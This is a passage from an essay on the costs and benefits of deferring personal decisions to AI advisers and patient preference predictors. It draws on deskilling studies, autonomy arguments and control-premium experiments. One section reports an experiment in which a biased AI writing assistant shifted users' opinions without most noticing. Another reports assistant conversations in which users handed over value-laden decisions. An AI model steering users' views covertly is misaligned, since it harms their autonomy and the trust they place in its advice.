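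*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes decisions about whether to marry that raise the same problem. In one case, the person will prefer whichever life they choose. In another, they will regret either choice, because marrying would give them perfectionist ideas about marriage and staying single would relax their standards. If we judged advisers by asking the person afterwards which life they preferred, any advice would seem right in the first case and wrong in the second.

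An adviser paid according to clients' later satisfaction could also do well by choosing jobs that change people so that they come to admire those jobs. A choice engine that learned from customers' ratings might do the same without anyone intending it. This is one way the system's standard could gradually replace the person's, as McCord fears. The same doubt applies to the imagined machine that predicted C would recover and be glad to be alive. Her gladness would count for something, but she might have been glad only because she cared less about a life that "sparkles".

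Later satisfaction is better evidence that a choice was good when the choice doesn't change the person's values. Someone who is still pleased with a mattress after five years probably chose a good one. Regret may also be more informative than satisfaction, because people have some tendency to make peace with whatever they chose, and someone who regrets a choice does so despite that tendency.

### What a fair test would need

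A researcher could not have measured Ana's record of seven in ten just by watching her, because each time she chooses, she takes one job and nobody finds out how the other would have gone.

Researchers could get around this by comparing groups. They might recruit 300 people who each have several job offers, then randomly assign 100 to defer to the adviser, 100 to hear the adviser's opinion and then decide, and 100 to choose alone. Before anyone chose, each person would write down what they wanted from a job. Some years later, raters who didn't know who was in which group would compare the jobs with these notes. The participants would also rate their jobs by what they valued at that point.

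If the people who deferred did better only by their later values, the adviser might have succeeded just by changing what they valued. Doing better by their earlier values too would rule that out. The adviser should not help choose the measures or score the results. The researchers should also check how well people would do with a crude rule, such as taking the job with the shortest commute, because an adviser who only matched that rule would hardly be worth consulting. A good result on jobs would be little evidence about marriages or investments, so it wouldn't justify trusting the adviser on everything.

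An experiment like this still couldn't say which standard should win when people's earlier and later values disagree.

### How well do families know what patients want?

Medicine has come closest to testing whether someone else can make a person's choices by that person's own standard. When patients are too ill to decide, relatives often must decide for them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards they can use. They can choose what the patient would have chosen ("substituted judgment") or what would be best for the patient's overall well-being ("best interests").

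Because an unconscious patient can't say whether relatives chose what the patient would want, researchers ask people who can still make their own decisions what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke. They separately ask a relative to guess the answers. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and that more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment the patient needed to stay alive.

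*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* found that the surrogates were right 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 72%). They did better on scenarios about the patient's current health (79%) than on those about dementia (58%), although people with dementia are among the patients who most need someone to decide for them. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with studies ranging from 33% to 100%.

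The evidence is mixed on whether discussing the patient's wishes makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement after one informal conversation, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But in a 1994 study of 50 pairs, included in the dementia review, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

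Even 68% may overstate how much relatives know about the particular patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who were asked about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 96% of surrogates guessed correctly. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have done slightly better. Across all the scenarios, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was never higher than 0.18.

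Patients' preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Even a relative who perfectly remembered what a patient said last year would sometimes be wrong about what the patient wants now.

### Predicting the patient's choice with a computer

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that people's treatment preferences correlate with characteristics such as age, religion and education. Researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, their values and the treatments they would want. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

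Critics objected that this would treat patients as members of groups. Two religious widows of eighty might have opposite views about ventilators yet get the same prediction. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed further training a language model on material by or about the individual patient, such as emails and health records. The model could also offer reasons for families to consider. For example, it might find a 1990 email in which a patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state.

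The first working predictor was less ambitious. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, one from information that health records are likely to contain, and one that added more about individual preferences. They tested the models by cross-validation, fitting each to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest. The models were correct up to 70.6% of the time, and all three predicted people's choices more accurately than their own partners did.

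The comparison with partners is impressive, since the partners had known the respondents for years. But how much the models' accuracy reflects differences between individuals depends on how many people wanted CPR. If 65% did, always predicting "yes" would be right 65% of the time, and the best model would be less than six points better. The survey also asked about an imagined emergency, and people may feel differently in a real one.

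In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a personal predictor. Fifteen people aged 40 or over in Singapore told an AI agent, built on the language model GPT-4o, what they valued in life and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each one, they decided whether they would want CPR, saw the agent's recommendation, and said whether they agreed.

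After seeing the agent's recommendation, participants agreed with it in 65 of 75 decisions (87%). In 9 of those 65, they had chosen the opposite beforehand, so the agent matched the choices they made on their own in only 56 decisions (75%). In those 9 cases, the agent's reasons may have helped participants see what they really wanted, or may have persuaded them to want something else. Either way, their agreement isn't independent evidence that the agent understood them.

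A crude rule does surprisingly well here too. Recommending CPR in the first two scenarios, where the outlook was better, and advising against it in the other three would have matched 53 of the 75 choices without any information about the participants. The agent matched 56. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because it is easier to find a good rule after seeing the answers. The study was also too small to measure accuracy well, since it was designed to explore how people might use such an agent.

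As of April 2026, Earp's group had not finished building and testing its own predictor. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues take encouragement from a project in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind used interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched about 68%. The survey was not about medical treatment.

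### Which preferences should a predictor predict?

Earp and colleagues think doctors should follow a patient's deeper values rather than whatever the patient would in fact have chosen. They give the example of someone who refused intravenous drugs out of terror of needles. They think doctors should give the drugs if that person is now unconscious. This moves the standard from what people choose when left alone towards what they would want without error or fear.

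The existing tests score a prediction as correct when it matches what someone says they would choose, so they don't measure whether it reflects the person's real values. They would mark a predictor wrong for discounting a patient's fear of needles, even though its designers wanted it to do that. To count that prediction as correct, someone would have to decide which of the patient's stated choices reflected her real values, and the predictor's measured accuracy would then depend partly on that person's judgement.

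Asking patients who recover doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the illness may have changed them. Earp and colleagues propose studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from older information about these people, then compare the predictions with what they say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after they recover. If a patient's answers before and after agreed, they would be fairly good evidence of what the patient wanted. If they didn't, researchers would face the same conflict between earlier and later values as in the test of Ana's adviser.

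Families may not accept the patient's standard. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a tool that predicts the patient's preferences, and the other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how these decisions are made.

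### Is a correctly predicted choice a choice?

In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) argue that even a predictor that was always right wouldn't be enough to respect a patient's autonomy. A decision could match the patient's wishes by luck, so they think it also matters who makes the decision and how. In their view, only another autonomous person who understands the patient's reasons can fully respect the patient's autonomy. Both later worked on the Swiss predictor, so they evidently think predictions have some use.

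Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, likewise denies that delivering the right treatment is the same as respecting autonomy. He argues that if acting on someone's presumed values were enough, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever the patient would probably have approved. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that a competent patient's actual choice takes priority, and that predictions are for patients who can't choose. They add that acting on an unconscious patient's known values respects her former autonomy better than ignoring them.

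This reply is convincing, but making it means accepting the main point of the objection. Other people can learn from a prediction what someone would choose, but it doesn't give them the permission that a choice would. If a pipe bursts in your flat while you are on a plane, a neighbour who correctly predicts that you would want her to break the lock may do so. If you are at home and she could knock, she may not break in, even though her prediction is just as accurate.

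A patient torn between a longer life and a clearer mind may have no settled wish for a predictor to identify. A well-calibrated predictor would then give even odds. If it gave a confident answer, a family might take comfort in having followed a wish that the patient never had.

Nobody can offer an unconscious patient the real choice, though, so the objection favours relatives over a computer only if it matters that a person decides. It may matter, because a daughter who sits with her father and tries to work out what he would want is doing something for him that a program can't do. But if her guess is much less accurate than the program's, he may end up with treatment he would have hated or a death he would not have chosen.

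Predictors might also be useful before people lose capacity. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a predictor could draft a person's advance directive, a document that records the treatment they would want, and the person could then correct and approve it. Their approval would turn the prediction into a choice. Before relying on such drafts, researchers should check whether people correct the mistakes in them or come to accept those mistakes, as some of Sim's participants came to agree with the agent.

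## What repeated deferring does to a person's judgement

A person can correct a predictor's draft only if she can still tell what is wrong with it. In the example so far, Ana's own record has stayed at seven in ten however often she defers. But both her record and her ability to tell what she wants may depend on how much practice she gets at choosing.

In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that people exercise their powers of perception and judgement only when they make a choice. In a passage that Brendan McCord quotes for the Cosmos Institute, he writes that someone who acts out of custom "gains no practice either in discerning or in desiring what is best", and that mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". Mill was attacking custom, but his point is about what happens to the person who follows it, so it should apply to following good advice as well. Unlike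 his argument that people know their own circumstances best, this one doesn't get weaker as advisers learn more.

### Why practice might matter

Ana might want to practise making decisions because she will need the skill later. Her adviser could close down or start taking money from a recruiter, and then she would have to choose for herself or find someone else to trust. This is a weaker reason to keep making her own decisions than it may seem. Suppose she defers on ten decisions, gaining 20 points on each, and her own record then falls from seven in ten to six in ten. She has gained 200 points and will lose 10 on each later decision she makes alone, so deferring would leave her worse off only after more than 20 such decisions. Her skill would probably also recover as she used it again. The argument for practising is stronger if one later decision matters much more than the others, or if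 she has also become worse at telling a good adviser from a bad one.

In the same chapter, Mill grants that someone might be guided along a good path without using his own judgement, but asks what his worth as a human being would then be. He thought it matters what sort of people we are as well as what we do. On this view, a developed mind is part of a good life, much as friendship is, and would be worth having even if it never got anyone a better job.

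If the adviser never failed and was always available, the practical argument for exercising one's own judgement would almost disappear. Ana would no more need to judge employers than most people need to navigate by the stars. She would still need to know what she cared about, but the only other argument left would be that a developed mind is good in itself.

Someone can accept that claim and still doubt that Ana has to make her own decisions. People use their judgement without deciding anything when they argue about a film or second-guess a football manager. Ana could likewise work out which job she would have picked and then take the adviser's pick. It is less clear that she would keep doing this for years when nothing depended on it.

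### The Whispering Earring

In Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring", an earring tells its wearer what would make them happiest, and it is never wrong. Its first advice is always to take it off. If the wearer keeps it on, it advises them on large decisions, then on what to have for breakfast, and eventually on how to move their muscles. Of 274 recorded wearers, none regretted following its advice, and those who disobeyed always regretted it. Most became rich and well loved. But by the time they died, the neocortex, the part of the brain people most associate with language and deliberation, had wasted away.

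Most readers take the story as a warning that people who hand over their agency, even to something that serves them perfectly, become prosperous puppets. Some have applied it to people who let AI assistants run their lives. A 2026 essay, *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring*, argues that the story doesn't support this conclusion. The wearers still lead coherent lives and love their families, so the earring must be doing what their brains used to do. The essayist thinks that if it reproduces a person's memories, goals and values accurately enough, it contains that person, who has survived on better hardware. The philosopher Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters in survival would support this. The essayist also compares the earring to stimulants for ADHD, which help people do what they already wanted to do, and reads the earring's first piece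 of advice as something like informed consent.

Even if the wearers survive, it isn't clear that they still use their judgement. The essay compares a copied mind to a computer program that gives the same answers as an abacus. But the earring gives better answers than its wearer would have given, which is why people wear it. To do this it has to know what the wearer would enjoy, as someone may know what an old friend will like on a menu, but it needn't weigh the options as the wearer would. If it does weigh them that way, perhaps the wearer's judgement is still at work and Mill has less to object to, but if it only predicts what will make them happy, nobody is using that judgement any more.

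The wearers' shrunken brains also make the story a poor test of Mill's view. As the essay points out, real brains don't shrink like this from disuse, even during decades of unconsciousness. Without the brain damage, a wearer is much like the woman who lets an adviser make all her decisions for forty years. Readers who find the story harmless without the damage were probably reacting to the damage. Those who still find it disturbing may agree with Mill, or they may doubt that anyone could have no regrets.

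### McCord's ratchet

McCord uses Mill's argument to criticize Sunstein's proposal for choice engines. Sunstein remarks that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic", but McCord thinks he considers only the epistemic side, treating freedom of choice as a way of using what people know and overlooking what choosing does to them.

In McCord's argument, a choice engine picks better than Ana does, so it makes sense for her to defer. While she defers she gets no practice, and her judgement weakens. The engine is now further ahead of her, so deferring makes even more sense. McCord calls this a ratchet. Nobody deceives or coerces Ana, and each decision goes better than if she had made it herself.

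Suppose that Ana's judgement declines with disuse and that the engine improves a little as it learns about her.

| | Ana's average alone | Engine's average | What she gives up by deciding for herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| After five years of deferring | 62 | 92 | 30 |
| After ten years of deferring | 55 | 94 | 39 |

If Ana thinks making her own choices is worth 25 points, she should decide for herself at the start. But suppose she is ill one year, lets the engine take over and doesn't get round to stopping. Five years later she can still opt out, but that has become a much worse idea, so she has reason to keep deferring even though she values choosing exactly as much as before. McCord adds that she would be badly placed to notice if the engine's owners began to exploit her.

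McCord also asks who would decide whether Ana was doing well. Sunstein wants engines to steer people toward what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased. Someone then has to decide whether Ana's taste for a lively office is a preference or a bias, and McCord thinks the engine will end up deciding. Each recommendation Ana accepts may also shape what she wants next, until her wants and the engine's recommendations match. She would then be doing very well by any measure of satisfaction, but she would no longer be setting the standard herself. McCord calls this "constitutional drift" and thinks it would feel to Ana like self-improvement.

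### Where the argument could fail

A large gap between Ana and the engine makes deferring more attractive than deciding alone, but she could also hear the engine's reasons and then decide, which would give her some practice. She could take the lost practice into account and defer less often, just as people take the stairs when there is a lift. People also don't reliably defer to whatever performs best. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites decades of research in which people sometimes relied on machines too much and sometimes rejected them after seeing a mistake.

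Deferring might also improve Ana's judgement. An apprentice who follows a master's instructions for years, and sees the results, learns what good work looks like. Ana could learn from good recommendations in the same way, though probably much less if the engine gave her only a verdict.

Even if Ana's judgement got worse, her record in choices between two jobs shouldn't fall much below five in ten, because she could match that by tossing a coin. Deferring could also lead her to defer more without any loss of skill, if it made her less confident. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI. If Ana is still right seven times in ten but has come to believe she is right only half the time, she will defer as if she had lost the skill.

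The claim about standards seems too strong as McCord states it. Ana could write down what she wants from a job before she consults the engine, and tell it that she likes lively offices and isn't confused about this. Growing agreement between them also wouldn't show that she had drifted, because an engine that was simply getting to know her would agree with her more and more.

AI can change people's views without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI assistant biased toward one side. They were more likely than a control group to argue for that side, and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, compared with 30% when it contradicted that view. The experiment covered one opinion and one session, so it is weak evidence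 about how people's deepest commitments would change over ten years. But it suggests that asking Ana wouldn't be enough to establish whether the engine had influenced her.

### Learning mathematics with AI

The best evidence that help can leave people less able to manage without it comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. While practising mathematics, some students used a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, others used a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and a control group had no AI. The researchers then tested everyone without AI.

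During practice, students using the ordinary version scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those using the protective version scored 127% higher. On the unaided test, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. If the students without AI had averaged 60 marks, those who had used the ordinary version would have averaged about 50. The protective version largely removed this harm.

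Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary version as a "crutch", getting answers from it instead of working them out. This supports the second step of McCord's ratchet, and the control group makes it hard to attribute the result to something else. But these students were learning something new, so the experiment shows that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, not that it can erode one they already have. The results may therefore apply less to Ana, who has been judging jobs for years, than to a teenager who has a choice engine from the start and never learns to choose without one.

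The difference between the two tutors is also evidence that decline is not inevitable. Both helped a great deal, but the one that helped more during practice did much less damage afterwards.

### Doctors who got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four centres in Poland that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was then on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

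Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors may have lost skill, or they may have paid less attention on days without AI because they had got used to having it. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which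 is when they do much of the examination.

Another of the study's figures makes it less likely that lost skill explains the whole fall. In the three months after the AI was introduced, doctors working with it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Yet in a review of 44 trials that Zhou cites, this kind of AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If lost skill explains the whole fall, the doctors must have got so much worse in three months that the AI couldn't make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had also made the unaided doctors in those trials worse. That is possible, but a change in patients or workload would also explain why detection was low both with and without the AI.

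*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports on a later trial, in which 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The seven inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. The rates before and after did not differ significantly once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients and examinations. The AI helped these doctors while they had it, but seems neither to have improved their own skills much nor to have harmed them.

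This null result is useful but imprecise. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34, which from a baseline of 31.9% is roughly consistent with anything between a fall to 27% and a rise to 39%. Inexperienced doctors might also have been expected to improve over hundreds of examinations, and without a group who never used AI, we can't tell whether AI slowed that improvement. A review of cancer detection, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. It contrasts an observational study that found a decline in skill with a prospective trial, probably this one, that found neither a gain nor a loss.

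### Handing decisions to Claude

These studies measure how well people do mathematics or spot polyps. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks at decisions much more like Ana's. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The last category includes conversations in which people hand over decisions that involve their values.

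Severe cases, in which a user handed over many decisions in different parts of life, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Milder problems were more common, and their frequency varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users asked what to write to a partner, sent Claude's words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few seemed unable to manage without Claude, asking, for example, "should I shower or eat first".

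About 18 of every 100,000 conversations showed signs that someone had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some people who had sent messages Claude drafted said "it wasn't me" or wished they had trusted their intuition. The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a message may never go back and say so.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk were rated better than average. But ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having made a judgement or taken an action that wasn't really theirs. So people seem to like handing over a decision at the time, though some later dislike the result. The favourable ratings are weak evidence that the advice was good, because most people give them before they can know how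 things will turn out.

The researchers distinguish all this from deferring itself. In their view, a person who defers hasn't lost anything if her beliefs are accurate and her actions fit her values. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's judgement got worse with continued use. Nobody else seems to have measured this properly. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno wrote in June 2026 that research on how repeated delegation to language models affects people's capacity to deliberate is "almost entirely absent". There is good evidence that AI can get in the way of learning a skill, and mixed evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have, but McCord's ratchet is about judgement over a whole life, and nobody has tested it on that scale.

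### Losing a skill and losing self-governance

A doctor who, after working with AI, misses more polyps without it has become a worse endoscopist, but she still runs her own life as much as before. People also lost most of their skill at mental arithmetic by relying on calculators, and this didn't make them less self-governing. Buijsman and colleagues think this loss is harmless because calculators hardly ever fail, people can easily spot serious errors, and children learn how numbers work before they come to rely on a calculator. They doubt that AI systems meet these conditions, since users often can't tell when an AI is wrong.

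A person can also choose badly and still govern herself. If Ana's record fell from 70 to 60 but she kept making her own decisions, she would govern herself as much as before, though less well.

Ana can't shape her life by her own values unless she keeps certain abilities. She has to be able to tell what matters to her, notice when a recommendation conflicts with it, and act without asking permission. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They wouldn't call you disempowered for forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have GPS, but they would if you lost a skill you needed to see the world accurately or act on your values. By this test, the user who couldn't decide whether to shower or eat first had a more serious problem than the students who did badly in mathematics, though we don't know whether relying on Claude caused it or she relied on Claude because she was already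 struggling.

Researchers could study these abilities directly. They might ask people what they want from a job, let some of them defer to an adviser for a year while the rest make their own choices, and then, without warning, give both groups a recommendation that plainly conflicts with what they said. If the people who had deferred were much less likely to object, that would be better evidence for McCord than any fall in test scores.

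### Asking questions instead of giving answers

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) proposes that AI should behave more like a good philosophy tutor than like someone arranging a cafeteria. A tutor makes sure students have faced the main questions about a subject, rather than trying to win them over to a particular view. Students can learn a great deal even if their answers differ from hers.

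Koralus thinks a question can change someone's mind and leave the new view fully their own. Suppose Ana is leaning toward the bank, and the adviser asks what she was doing the last time she enjoyed a day's work. She remembers building a shed with her sister and starts to think about the boatyard. The question came from the adviser, but she changed her mind for a reason she could see for herself. Koralus thinks people naturally aim for judgements that would hold up under further relevant questions, a state he calls "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question, and that help toward that state preserves autonomy, whoever provides it.

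Questions can also pressure people. Koralus gives the example of a food delivery app that asks a hurried customer whether they have seen what is most popular today. The customer may order it for fear of missing out, which they wouldn't think a good reason on reflection. So he requires that the AI really aim to help the person reach a view that would survive reflection, and that it keep their information private and under their control.

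This may not be enough. An adviser who sincerely believed Ana belonged at the boatyard could ask only questions likely to lead her there, and Ana would feel she had worked it out alone. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own view affects which questions she asks. Ana would be safer if she could ask which questions the adviser had left out, or put the same choice to a second adviser who favoured a different job.

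Questioning also takes time and can't pass on patterns that an adviser can't put into words, and many people may not want a tutor. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores responses to help train an AI assistant. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so companies that want an assistant to encourage users to work through questions themselves will probably have to train it specifically to do so. The mathematics experiment gives some reason to think this training would be worthwhile, although a choice between two good lives may not have a right answer as an algebra problem does.

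### Keeping skills in use

Buijsman and colleagues focus on how people and AI divide the work. They recommend warnings when an AI is likely to fail, for instance because a case is unlike those it learned from. Ana's adviser could tell her that it learned from only three people like her who went to a boatyard. She would then know when her own judgement was most worth using, which is better than watching for mistakes all the time.

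They also advise against giving a person the job of checking an AI's work, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare mistakes. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system each read the scans independently, and a woman went for further tests if either of them found something suspicious. This worked better than having two radiologists, and the radiologist got as much practice as before. Ana could do the same by writing down her own pick before she hears the adviser's. This would take her a few evenings and wouldn't make her results worse, and if the two picks differed, she could take that as a reason to keep looking.

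Where people have to work closely with an AI, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without it, as pilots practise flying by hand. They also recommend "positive friction", such as a pause that requires people to say what matters to them before they see a recommendation. This is meant to help people notice when their values are shifting and decide whether they approve. Little research has tested whether these measures work. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

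If Ana practised by making every fifth decision without the adviser, her average would fall from 90 to 86. Her mistakes would matter less if she practised on small decisions, though these might not prepare her for large ones. With an ordinary adviser, losing 4 points may be worthwhile if it means she can manage when the adviser fails. With an adviser that never failed, she would have reason to accept the loss only if she agreed with Mill that a developed mind is worth having for its own sake.

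## What people give up to keep a decision

Practice is one reason for Ana to keep some decisions. People also turn down better deciders when they have nothing to practise for, and economists have tried to measure how much they will give up to do so. *The Significance of Choice* (1988), by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, distinguishes three reasons for wanting a choice to be one's own, and these make the economists' results easier to interpret.

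Choosing for oneself may bring better results. A diner who orders for himself usually gets something he likes, because he knows his own tastes. This reason is weaker when he recognizes nothing on the menu and the waiter knows the food well. A choice may also express who someone is. A man may want to pick his wife's anniversary present because it is supposed to show what he thinks of her. A shop assistant's pick wouldn't show that, even if his wife liked it more. Being denied a choice can also mark a person as incompetent. A woman whose parents choose her spouse may feel that they are treating her as a child if most adults around her choose their own, but she may not feel this if everyone's parents choose.

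Ana knows the adviser gets better results, and nobody denies her a choice when she asks the adviser to decide. So the only one of these reasons that clearly applies to her is that her job may express who she is. The experiments most relevant to her are those in which people know someone else would do better, haven't been slighted, and still pay to keep the decision.

### Betting on yourself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a stranger's answer to a different one. Their working paper of the same name (2012) describes the design in detail. The participants were 108 people at the University of Delaware, mostly students. In the main version, each participant previewed ten reasoning questions from her own quiz and ten from her partner's, for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance that each would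 be answered correctly. Then she made ten choices between a bet on herself and a bet on her partner. Each bet paid $20 if the answer was right. She could see her earlier estimates but not the questions.

This design separates a preference for control from overconfidence. An overconfident participant overestimates the chance that her answers are right, but the researchers compared her bets with her own estimates, which already include that error. The table shows the results for the 86 participants who gave estimates.

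| | Bet on themselves | Would have done so, going by their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All 813 choices | 59.9% | 56.3% |
| 234 choices where the estimates were within 10 points | 65.8% | 53.8% |

People who judged the chances correctly and cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time, but the actual rate was higher. Overconfidence explains about two thirds of the difference, and the rest seems to reflect a preference for control.

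The published abstract gives a larger gap, with participants betting on themselves 64.9% of the time when their beliefs implied a rate of 56.4%. In the working paper, 64.9% was the rate among 22 further participants who looked at the questions and chose a bet without estimating the chances. People seem to pay more for control when the cost isn't written in front of them, so some of the larger gap may come from not noticing the cost.

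Owens and colleagues found that participants gave up, on average, between $0.62 and $1.19 per choice to bet on themselves, or 8% to 15% of their expected earnings. The lower figure counts people as paying for control only if they at least once took a bet they thought was worse. Few people were close to the average. By the stricter rule, 45 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent pattern paid nothing, 18 paid for control, and 6 paid to avoid it.

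These bets resemble Ana's choice, since each either pays in full or pays nothing. The average participant gave up 3 to 6 percentage points in the chance of winning to keep control. If Ana valued control that much, she would decide for herself rather than defer to an adviser who was right 72 times in 100, but she would defer to one who was right 90 times. Even the 18 participants who clearly gave up some chance of winning for control gave up about 15 points on average, less than the 20 Ana would give up by rejecting the second adviser. But the participants were students answering puzzles for $20, and Ana is choosing how to spend the next five years, so their results are weak evidence of how much she would or should give up.

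### How well the quiz isolates control

The measurement depends on honest estimates, so Owens and colleagues sometimes paid participants according to their estimates. The computer drew a random percentage. When a participant's estimate was higher than that, she won $20 if the answer was right. Otherwise she got a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning. Someone who cares only about money does best by stating what she really believes.

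Someone who enjoys relying on herself may overstate her chance of being right. Suppose she thinks she has a 60% chance but says 65%, because she would rather bet on her own answer than on a lottery. If she then bets on herself over a partner with a 63% chance, she seems to be following the odds, but she is giving up what she believes is a better chance of winning to keep control. The experiment could therefore underestimate how much people value control.

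The preference for control could also be partly a dislike of the unknown, since people know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's. To test this, the researchers told some participants how well the partner had done on an earlier quiz, how confident the partner was, and how many people had previously got the question right. In this group, the gap between people's bets and their estimates almost vanished, to 0.4 points, but the average amount that individuals would give up for control was higher than in the other groups. It is hard to know which of these conflicting results to believe, because the group had 26 people and one of them chose the worse-looking partner six times.

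A more basic limitation is that participants had the final say whichever way they bet, as Ana does when she defers. They paid instead to have their winnings depend on their own performance.

### A price for the right to decide

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, came closer to measuring the value of being the one who decides. In their experiment, one participant, the principal, could keep the right to choose between two projects or pass it to another, the agent, whose interests differed from hers. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to put in. Effort cost money but made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to hand over the decision.

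At exactly that level of effort, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds, and the researchers later asked her what each gamble was worth to her, without mentioning principals or agents. Suppose she valued the gamble from keeping the decision at 100 and the one from handing it over at 117. She had treated the two as equal when the first came with the right to decide, so that right must have been worth about 17 to her. The average difference in the experiment was about 17%.

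Overconfidence can hardly explain this, because effort fixed the chance of success and left no skill to overrate. Risk aversion can hardly explain it either, because the principal put her own values on both gambles. But the method assumes that she could work out what level of effort would leave her indifferent. If she asked too much of the agent out of caution, she would seem to value the decision more than she did. Some of the 17% may also reflect pleasure in having power over the agent's pay, or reluctance to depend on someone who wanted a different project. Ana has less reason for that reluctance, because her adviser wants what is good for her.

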